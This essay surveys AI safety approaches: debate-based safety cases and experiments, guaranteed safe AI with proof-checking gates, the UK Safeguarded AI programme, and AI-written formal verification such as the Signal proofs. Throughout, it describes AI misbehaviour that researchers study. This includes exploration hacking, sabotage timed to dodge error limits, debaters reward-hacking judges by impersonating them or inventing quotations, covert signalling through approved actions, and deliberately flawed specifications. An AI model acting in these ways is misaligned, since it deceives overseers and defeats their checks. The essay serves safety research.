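In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a developer would have to establish before relying on a model trained this way. In their example, an AI agent does AI research in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It sends out something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results.

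The developer first has to show that the agent has become good at debate, meaning that neither side could do much better by changing its strategy. A plateau in training is some evidence, but the model might have stopped improving for another reason, such as exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a model might never try a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest some ways to detect this, such as training Bob further while holding his opponent Alice fixed and seeing whether Alice's reward drops. They call the lack of a reliable method a major gap, and they expect that closing it will take new techniques for examining models from the inside. Those techniques may not carry over to a new architecture.

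Second, winning has to require correct answers. Obfuscation must not help a debater win, the relevant arguments must be stable, and the judges must not make systematic mistakes, though random ones should average out over training. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. They also point out that a debater could use one term in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim might not notice.

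Third, the agent has to stay honest after deployment. Buhl and colleagues would keep training it on debates about its actual work, so that it is always under the same pressure to be honest as before.

Fourth, the setting has to tolerate some mistakes, because the argument limits how often the agent errs but doesn't rule errors out. The sketch assumes that each remaining error is as harmful as possible, and for that reason describes the argument as having "a 'control' flavour". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1 per cent of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the thousandth would have the same error rate. Resetting the data centre wouldn't prevent this, since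 the agent could pick the bad run at random. The developer would have to rely on a further safeguard in the sketch. A separate version of the model debates each finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They offer only tentative ideas for settings where a few errors could be catastrophic.

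### Do debates help judges?

Most early experiments tested how accurately judges answered questions about long stories they hadn't read. In 2022, short debates failed to improve judges' accuracy. Later experiments did better by giving the debaters, but not the judge, access to the story. Khan and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that, in this setup, debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. This supported the central claim, since greater persuasive skill seemed to favour the truth. But a superhuman system's advantage may lie in its reasoning, which experiments with a hidden document don't test. When a Google DeepMind team removed the hidden text the same year, judges who read a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question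 without one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation, based on tasks in code and logic. It compares debate with the standard baseline, consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings of models that showed no benefit, the judges did much less checking once a critic was added, and summarised its objections as if they were testimony. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

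People may make better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments before non-expert human judges. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 after). A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

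That is a real improvement, but guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and the judges in the debate condition started below that. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant. Among model judges, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could have been due to chance.

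A good objection helps only if the judge recognises it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetorical strategies give one debater an advantage with human judges. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares how well language models and people persuade others of true and false claims. The models gained less from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did, and they persuaded listeners who weren't confident to begin with equally well of true and false claims. No opponent answered the models, so this doesn't refute the central claim. But it suggests that debate has to rely on the opponent's objections to favour the truth, because listeners' instincts provide little help.

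### Training models to debate

Most of the experiments on judges used models prompted to debate, whereas the theorems concern players that have learned to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a critique, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

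In the baseline, Alice had no critic and soon learned to fool the judge. She used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 in the baseline and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and direct reward (2.1 of 4.7 points).

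The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, once writing that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer", but training then overrode the instruction and she ended up about as accurate as before. This is the best experimental support for the idea that debate can work whatever a model's starting aims. However, an instruction in a prompt is a weak substitute for a goal, and a model that obeys a prompt isn't protecting its aims from training the way an exploration hacker would.

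The same experiments showed how the critic can cheat. Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, though they also keep Bob from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply largely made up for the weaker judge, so rebuttals did better here than in the tests on untrained debaters. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. In a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, Alice's accuracy also rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge.

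The best strategy against a fallible judge includes exploiting its mistakes, so better training can make winning depend less on telling the truth. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming a judge whose errors don't accumulate or favour one side. Mathematics is also the most favourable subject for debate. Kenton and colleagues warn that where correctness is a matter of judgement, a weak judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

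### What debate needs from the machine

Debate doesn't require readable reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, neither the judge nor the opponent could see a debater's chain of thought. Irving and colleagues noted that debate places no restriction on how the agents are built.

Debate doesn't always require language. "AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which the debaters argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Checking the ledger takes only arithmetic. For claims like these, the debaters must be able to break the claim into parts, and the judge must be able to check the last part.

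Human language matters to the judge when the question is something like whether a study is misleading, and to the debaters, who must predict what people would say at each step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras expect models to get much of this knowledge from pretraining. An agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning would have to learn it from the judges' verdicts, from which it would also learn the judges' weaknesses.

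Some knowledge may not break into parts. Buhl and colleagues worry that good research taste comes from having seen many examples and that nobody could defend it step by step. Byrnes's example of a company strategy based on six months of private learning raises the same difficulty. A system that learned more on its own would probably have more knowledge of this kind, which debate could not verify.

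A sudden jump in capability would be less of a problem for debate than for a chain of weaker supervisors, because Bob would improve along with Alice. The judge would not improve, however, so the debaters could fool it more easily.

Continual learning could undermine the premises about skill and honesty. Buhl and colleagues already assume that the agent keeps learning after deployment, but only from debates about its work. If it also learned from everything else it did, that learning could erode its honest play faster than the debates restored it. The agent might also discover ways to do serious harm with fewer bad actions, and the developer's estimate of how many errors are tolerable would then be too high.

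Cross-examination would also be harder. With today's models, developers can get an independent copy of a debater by deleting the earlier messages, and prover-estimator debate uses a similar step in its last round. If the system stored what it learned in its weights, deleting the messages would not erase it. Developers could restore a copy saved before the debate, but if the system learned quickly, that copy might lack the knowledge that the disputed answer depended on.

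## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a system's effects

A program that checks mathematical proofs is unaffected by the confident tone or invented quotation that might fool a weak judge in a debate, because it only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting a checker of this kind between an advanced AI system and the world. The system can propose anything, but a proposal takes effect only if a verifier shows that its consequences will be acceptable.

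Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, partly because relying on test results means assuming that conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, that record is weaker evidence of its safety once other drivers become more aggressive.

### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts: a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof, called a certificate. Where nobody can find a proof, Dalrymple and colleagues accept some weaker guarantees, such as a risk estimate that provably approaches the true value as the verifier does more computation.

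Let π be the system's policy, meaning how it picks an action from what it has observed so far. Let *m* be the world model and φ the specification. A guarantee then has the form

P(π violates φ) ≤ ε, for every course of events that *m* allows

Here ε is the largest acceptable risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide collectively. If ε is zero, the certificate rules out any violation within the model.

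A world model doesn't have to predict everything. A model of a street could allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe whichever way the pedestrian goes. Such a model is easier to get right than one that predicts the pedestrian's path. It also makes the car more cautious, and if the model allows for too many possible movements, the car may never be able to pull out.

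The limit ε applies only inside the model. In the real world,

P(violation) ≤ ε + P(the model is wrong in a way that matters)

If ε is one in a million and the model has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the bound is just over 1 per cent, and a better proof would hardly lower it. The risk of a model error also grows over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most *p* at each step, a proof covering *n* steps justifies a confidence of (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, that confidence is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000.

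They grade each part of the framework by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited, or one that provably agrees with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect | A formal statement of a broad safety property or, at the very top, of everything people might want |
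| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

A developer needs all three parts to be good. A perfect verifier with a poor specification would only prove the wrong thing.

### A tank that never overflows

Suppose an AI system controls the water in a tank, and the level must never rise above 100. At each step the controller adds or drains some water, and between 0 and 1 also flows in from outside. The limit on inflow is the world model, and the limit on the level is the specification. The developer requires the controller to add at most 5 when the level is at or below 94, and to drain 1 when it is above 94.

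If the level starts at or below 100, there are two cases to check:

- At or below 94, the next level is at most 94 + 5 + 1 = 100.
- Above 94, the controller drains 1 and at most 1 flows in, so the level can't rise.

A tank at or below 100 is therefore still at or below 100 one step later, and the same argument applies to every later step, so the tank never goes above 100.

The proof assumes nothing about the controller except that it obeys the rule. A controller trying to cause a flood could add 5 whenever the rule allowed it, and the level would still never pass 100. The developer can enforce the rule with a gate, a small program that checks each proposed action against the current level and drains 1 instead if the action would break the rule. The controller could then be a language model, a brain-like AGI or a person.

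Now suppose a storm raises the inflow to 3. The proof is still valid, but it assumes an inflow of at most 1, so it no longer applies to the real tank. From 94, the level can reach 94 + 5 + 3 = 102. If the storm continues, the level then rises by 2 at every step, even though the controller drains water as the rule requires.

The developer could have assumed an inflow of up to 3 from the beginning. The controller would then have to stop adding water above 92 and drain 3 instead of 1. From a level of 92 or below, the water could reach at most 92 + 5 + 3 = 100, and above 92 the drain would again cancel the inflow. The tank would need a bigger drain and would be kept slightly emptier.

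Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. In the tank example, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever the level rose by more than the amount the controller added plus 1. If the storm began when the level was 50, the backup might have time to open an emergency drain. If it began at 94, the level could already be 102 when the monitor first raised the alarm.

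### Proofs about weights and proofs about actions

Instead of checking each action, a developer could try to prove that the controller will always choose safe ones. If the controller is a neural network, the proof has to be about its weights. Researchers in neural-network verification take a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and try to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the range. A typical goal is to prove that an image classifier will keep giving the same label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

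The verification tool calculates upper and lower limits for the values in each layer from the limits on the layer before. These limits are often too loose to settle the question, so the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. The number of cases can grow exponentially. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition, combines these two techniques and can handle recurrent networks as well as transformers, so the approach isn't tied to one architecture.

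*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still describes neural-network verification as an open problem. Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The tools had at most six hours for each set of problems, on a machine with no more than one graphics processor. The problems involved networks such as ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier whose standard version has roughly 138 million weights. The tools can't necessarily settle every question about a network used in the competition.

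Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The properties these tools check are also much simpler than the ones that matter for a language model. A developer can express "no pixel changes by more than this amount" in numbers, but nobody knows how to do the same for "never helps anyone build a weapon".

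Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while real networks round their numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this can change the answer in borderline cases. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it makes conclusions about idealised networks irrelevant, which is too strong when a proof leaves a margin larger than any rounding error. But a hostile system might look for cases where the margin is too small.

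Dalrymple and colleagues' framework makes no assumption about how developers produced the AI system and doesn't require proofs about its weights. The system can remain impossible to interpret as long as the verifier can check its output, which may be an action, as with the tank, or a finished product. In one of their examples, a language model translates a program into another programming language. The verifier has to show that the new program does the same thing as the old one and is free of certain security flaws, so the certificate covers the program rather than the language model.

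Finding such a proof can take a lot of skilled work, though AI systems increasingly do it. Checking a proof is much easier, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it.

A proof about actions can cover any system behind the gate, whereas a proof about weights covers a single network, and developers must redo it when they retrain or replace that network. But a proof about actions usually requires a world model to connect an output with its consequences.

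### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers objections to the framework from several critics, including Andrew Dickson. Dickson argues that proofs can only be about simplified and uncertain representations of the world. Engineers formally verified software on the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this didn't guarantee a safe landing, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson thinks that biology and society are far too complex to model in the way the framework requires, and that nobody could collect enough data about their current state. He therefore doesn't expect proofs that a DNA synthesiser is safe, that a drone will never hurt anyone, or that a chatbot will never misinform.

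Proponents reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Such a cautious model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, and many problems don't require every detail. Proponents cite Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play well enough to beat most people in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. They acknowledge, though, that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's errors, which a guarantee would require.

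Dalrymple and colleagues argue more boldly that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier's model has to cover every plan that might work.

DNA synthesis is a good test of the dispute. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. The reply proposes the narrower check of comparing every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any combination could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the reply concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

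This answers the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough, but it replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter human cells". Dalrymple and colleagues' DNA example also covers toxic chemicals and other harmful substances, which can hurt people without infecting them. The narrower property would still be very useful, as long as nobody mistook it for harmlessness.

Dickson also expects any guarantees to last only a short time. The reply suggests that short guarantees may be enough if a simple backup controller can always take over. In the tank example, suppose the backup drains 1 at every step. Inflow is at most 1, so the backup can keep any level up to 100 from rising. The verifier then only has to check that the next action leaves the tank at 100 or below. At a level of 96, it could let the controller add 3, since 96 + 3 + 1 = 100, although the original rule would have forbidden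 this. The developer can repeat this short check at every step to get a guarantee with no time limit. A backup is harder to find for a self-driving car on a motorway, where switching off the controller would be dangerous.

Writing the specification may be as hard as building the world model. Whether advice is harmful can depend on facts about the listener's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A system that optimises strongly for a rough substitute will tend to find cases where satisfying the substitute doesn't achieve the real aim. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system where its parts are too hard to specify. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian. They add that developers can list states the system must avoid instead of writing down everything people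 value.

Dickson accepts that AI will help people find proofs, but he thinks modelling and specification are harder, and that AI may become good enough at them only when it is already dangerous. According to the reply, narrow AI assistants will draft models and look for surprising counterexamples, while people audit the results. It cites some early evidence of AI systems writing models of simple environments, a much easier task than producing an audited model of an economy.

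The reply also narrows the framework's scope, recommending it for scientifically well-understood fields, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The narrower scope makes the proposal much more credible, but it excludes many of the dangers that worry control researchers, including manipulation.

### Does the framework only move the problem?

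Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework leaves the hard part of the problem in place, because someone who doubts that an AI system is safe then has to be convinced that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would prefer developers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and arguing directly about whether each would happen. He said DNA synthesisers would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" to verify that their products are safe.

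Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states its assumptions openly, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same argument and adds that developers could reuse a world model and specification for many AI systems.

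Moving a problem is useful if that makes it easier to solve. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. To prove that the program never makes an illegal move, a verifier needs to know the rules but doesn't need to understand the program's strategy. The water in the tank likewise obeys simpler rules than a clever controller might. But a model that could predict how a political speech would affect a country might be as hard to build and trust as the AI that wrote the speech. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is convincing for problems like that, and the framework's defenders have mostly excluded them.

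He also doubts that verified software could replace general AI. He favours using AI to write such software, but expects machine learning to remain better at the tasks it does best. Building only tools that answer questions would not help either, he argues, because someone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and carrying out the answer.

The reply's best answer is that even narrow applications could make the world harder to attack. Verified software in power grids and water systems would protect them from hostile AI, even if the AI's developers hadn't used the framework. This doesn't solve the problem of the loop, though. A developer could add a gate that checks every action inside the loop, but nothing in the framework stops somebody else from running the same AI without the gate.

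### Does computability theory rule it out?

Some critics argue that nobody can verify general AI even in principle. They rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program will behave safely. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with an imaginary perfect verifier. An opponent writes an AI that runs this verifier on its own code, then behaves unsafely if the verdict is "safe" and safely if the verdict is "unsafe". The verdict is wrong in both cases, so the verifier can't be perfect.

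Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that no verifier for general AI can be infallible, approve every safe system and also be fast. The finiteness of computers doesn't help if a certificate has to cover every possible finite configuration. If an AI can rewrite itself in any way, no algorithm can always determine from the current version whether the next one will be safe. A second general AI appointed to supervise the first would raise the same verification problem.

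These limits apply to verifying arbitrary programs, which developers don't have to use. No method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but it is easy to show that a loop that counts to ten will. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI from parts they have already verified, combined in ways that preserve the proofs. They also describe a simpler approach, in which a judging program examines each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The AI has to finish producing an output before it can be judged, so they suggest limiting the number of steps. They consider writing the judging program the main practical difficulty.

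The tank's gate works the same way. Its controller could be any program, including one that rewrites itself, and Rice's theorem may well rule out predicting what it will propose. The proof only requires the gate to check the proposal once it arrives, and to drain 1 if nothing arrives in time, so it holds without such a prediction.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts much of this. A verifier could in principle check any single, fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, although the search might take impossibly long. Developers can also avoid the theorems by restricting what a system may do or by requiring it to prove that each action is safe. This will block some safe actions because their proofs are too long, but the check doesn't have to approve every safe action as long as it never approves an unsafe one. The theorems don't determine how useful the system would be under these limits, which depends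 on the task.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without examining each one. The tank proof, for example, covers every level up to 100, fractions included, in two short steps. The paper therefore goes too far when it argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time can look at only part of a system's behaviour, so that the system can always misbehave somewhere else. That argument does hold for testing.

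The result about self-modification is more important. It rules out a general method for certifying, once and for all, an AI that can rewrite itself without restriction. It also limits a gate that has to approve new software. If the AI proposes to install an arbitrary program on a power grid, the gate may be unable to determine whether the program is safe. It would then have to reject the program or require one written to be verifiable.

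### When the kind of AI changes

A gate that checks an AI's actions doesn't depend on its reasoning being readable, so it would still work if that reasoning became opaque. But a change of paradigm may make the gate harder to build. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write parts of the world model, partly because models trained on human-written code tend to produce code that people can read. An AI that had learned little from people might write something much harder to audit. World models finished before such a change would remain readable, which is a reason to build them while language models can help.

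With continual learning, a proof about the network's weights would stop applying as soon as the weights changed, so developers would have to pause the system and verify it again, or let it act without a certificate in the meantime. A gate on actions wouldn't need to change when the weights did. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot that keeps learning in use and whose specification includes never harming people. If the robot learned new skills, it might affect the home in ways that the original world model left out, so developers would have to keep extending the world model even if they never changed the gate.

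Gaps in the specification would matter more with agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The tank's specification has no lower limit on the water level, so the proof would hold even if the controller left a town without water. A language model might avoid this because it has learned from human text what water tanks are for, but an agent rewarded only for saving electricity might turn off the pumps.

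A sudden jump in capability wouldn't invalidate a proof, since the tank argument covers controllers of any intelligence. But a more capable system could find more unmodeled ways to affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They want to extend verification down to the chips and sensors, which would address known physical attacks.

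An approved action can also have effects that its specification doesn't cover. If the tank's controller can add any whole number from 0 to 5, each choice can carry about 2.6 bits of information, and a series of choices could send a message to someone watching the gauge. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This might work for some mathematical problems, but most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions, so the paper also suggests a looser limit on how much information the choice of solution can carry.

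The reply proposes the framework only for systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing. An AI that could do this could affect the world in ways that no existing world model describes. Developers would therefore need to know that their system was below this level before relying on a certificate, and after a sudden jump in ability they might not have time to find out.

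## The UK Safeguarded AI programme and its change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, has put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began as an attempt to build the framework from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and test it in industry. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author. ARIA has since dropped one part of the plan and redirected another, mainly because general-purpose AI improved faster than Dalrymple expected.

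### The original plan

The programme's first thesis, from early 2024, divided the work into mathematical tools, a dedicated AI workflow and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* website still describes the original calls for proposals.

One planned tool was a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and certificates. Another was a platform to store them and check the proofs. ARIA funded more than 20 teams to work out the theory and wanted them to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the language.

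For the AI workflow, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. The organisation would develop the machine learning needed to use the tools. ARIA offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

Other teams would then apply the resulting "gatekeeper AI" to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. For an electricity grid, a team might write down how power stations and demand behave, and require that the chance of a blackout be no higher than if the AI did nothing. The AI would propose a controller with a certificate, and the operator would install it only if the certificate passed the check. ARIA hoped that demonstrations like this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a gatekeeper.

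### Dropping the dedicated AI

In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team for the dedicated AI work. Dalrymple explained why in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway, and thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping the selection at once.

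ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It also widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

The decision left the programme dependent on general-purpose AI, which currently means language models. The dedicated team would probably have depended on language models too, since ARIA had set the money aside for fine-tuning. But ARIA no longer has a say in who builds the AI or how securely they build it, so it now has more reason not to rely on the AI's good behaviour.

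### The thesis of May 2026

Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), starts from the problem that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. She wants fleets of agents to produce formally verified artefacts, such as programs, chip designs and control systems with proofs that they have the properties they should.

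Ammann says the programme changed direction partly because of the pace of AI and partly because she thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so it now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA adds that fast progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not openly release AI with dangerous uses.

ARIA cancelled the next round of physical applications, though existing projects continue, and made cybersecurity the priority. In a funding call that closed in July 2026, it invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified software had already withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the proofs took too much labour for large systems, and Ammann expects AI to change that.

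| | Original thesis (2024) | New thesis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI | A dedicated workflow from one non-profit | Fleets of general-purpose agents |
| First applications | Physical systems and planning, such as energy networks and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
| How it would reduce danger | Powerful AI acts only through a gatekeeper | Critical systems become harder to attack |
| Who has to cooperate | Whoever runs the AI | Whoever runs the system under attack |

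The change in who has to cooperate makes the new plan a better hedge if Byrnes is right about how many groups could train a brain-like AGI, since many of them would not bother to use a gatekeeper. But a verified firewall would not stop an AI from persuading a water company's employee to hand over a password, or from sabotaging research inside a laboratory.

### Producing a proof and checking it

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), whose author used OpenAI's coding agent to write proofs, points out that nobody has to repeat the AI's search to check the result.

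Formal verification has mostly been confined to research projects because of the work of writing proofs, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*. AI systems are now taking over much of this work, though unevenly. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that settled 597 of 600 tasks on one benchmark, nine of them by proving that the given statement was false. On a separate sample of 2,000 statements about programs, the share it proved ranged from 84.1 per cent for statements about edge cases to 31 per cent for explicit contracts, which set out what a program requires and guarantees.

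Real distributed systems are harder to verify. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties. It proved all 15 for one system that keeps processors' memories consistent, but none for ZooKeeper, which companies use to coordinate their servers. Two weaker models proved properties only at their highest effort setting.

The supply of proofs therefore depends heavily on the model, but their validity does not if the checking is strict. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for Lean, warns that a file can compile without proving the intended statement. The service's fast check catches many such files, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the environment it runs in. Its developers say this assumption is rarely a problem with typical AI-written proofs. But a motivation-agnostic argument can't depend on proofs being typical, so it needs one of the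 slower, stricter checkers that already exist.

### Where trust in the model returns

Even a strict proof checker establishes only that a proof matches its formal statement. Lecture notes from MIT use the term "specification risk" for the danger that this statement differs from what people meant, and leave people responsible for it. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them.

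Suppose a bank wants a program that puts payments in date order, and lets an AI agent write the specification. The agent requires that no payment in the output have an earlier date than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain exactly the payments that went in.

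The agent could still mistranslate the corrected specification. For example, the bank may have meant the date each payment cleared, while the agent used the date the customer ordered it. The world model could also be wrong, for instance if the proof assumed that the computer never runs out of memory. The kernel would not detect either kind of mistake, and a hostile agent could make them on purpose.

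*FCP* (2026) provides some evidence about translation. It compared proofs with many trial runs on programs written by models, including some with planted faults. For a program that hides most of a payment card's number, the proofs exposed faulty versions that more than 130,000 trial runs had missed. But in a task about gift cards, the models' code passed every proof despite a misreading of the requirements, because two formal versions of them contained the same misreading. Asking a second model to translate the requirements therefore gives limited protection, especially since Goel and colleagues found that leading models increasingly make the same mistakes.

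A person has to check the translation, but doesn't have to read the whole proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that it is enough to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. This saves more work on some projects than on others, and the best large example so far comes from outside ARIA's programme.

### The Signal verification

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that they proved four kinds of property:

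- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: a conversation can become secure again after a temporary break-in.
- Authentication: each side can confirm whom it is talking to.
- Handshake secrecy: the keys that the two sides agree on at the start stay secret.

Most verification of cryptographic protocols covers only the design. Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs extend to the compiled machine code for a common type of processor, so they also rule out programming and compiler errors that would break the proved properties.

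The work took four weeks, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, a Spanish news report. DeepMind's researchers and several models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed each one. Gemini agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust, about one line for every 250 of proof.

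Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers' main lesson, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of their effort went into specifications. Xataka reports that Chaudhuri did not want AI to both set the goals and write the proofs, because the AI would be taking an exam it had written.

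The researchers also tested their specifications by restoring, in a copy of the code, two bugs that Signal had already fixed. The system proved that both faulty versions were insecure. This shows that the specifications were strict enough to exclude those two bugs, but they may not cover everything users care about.

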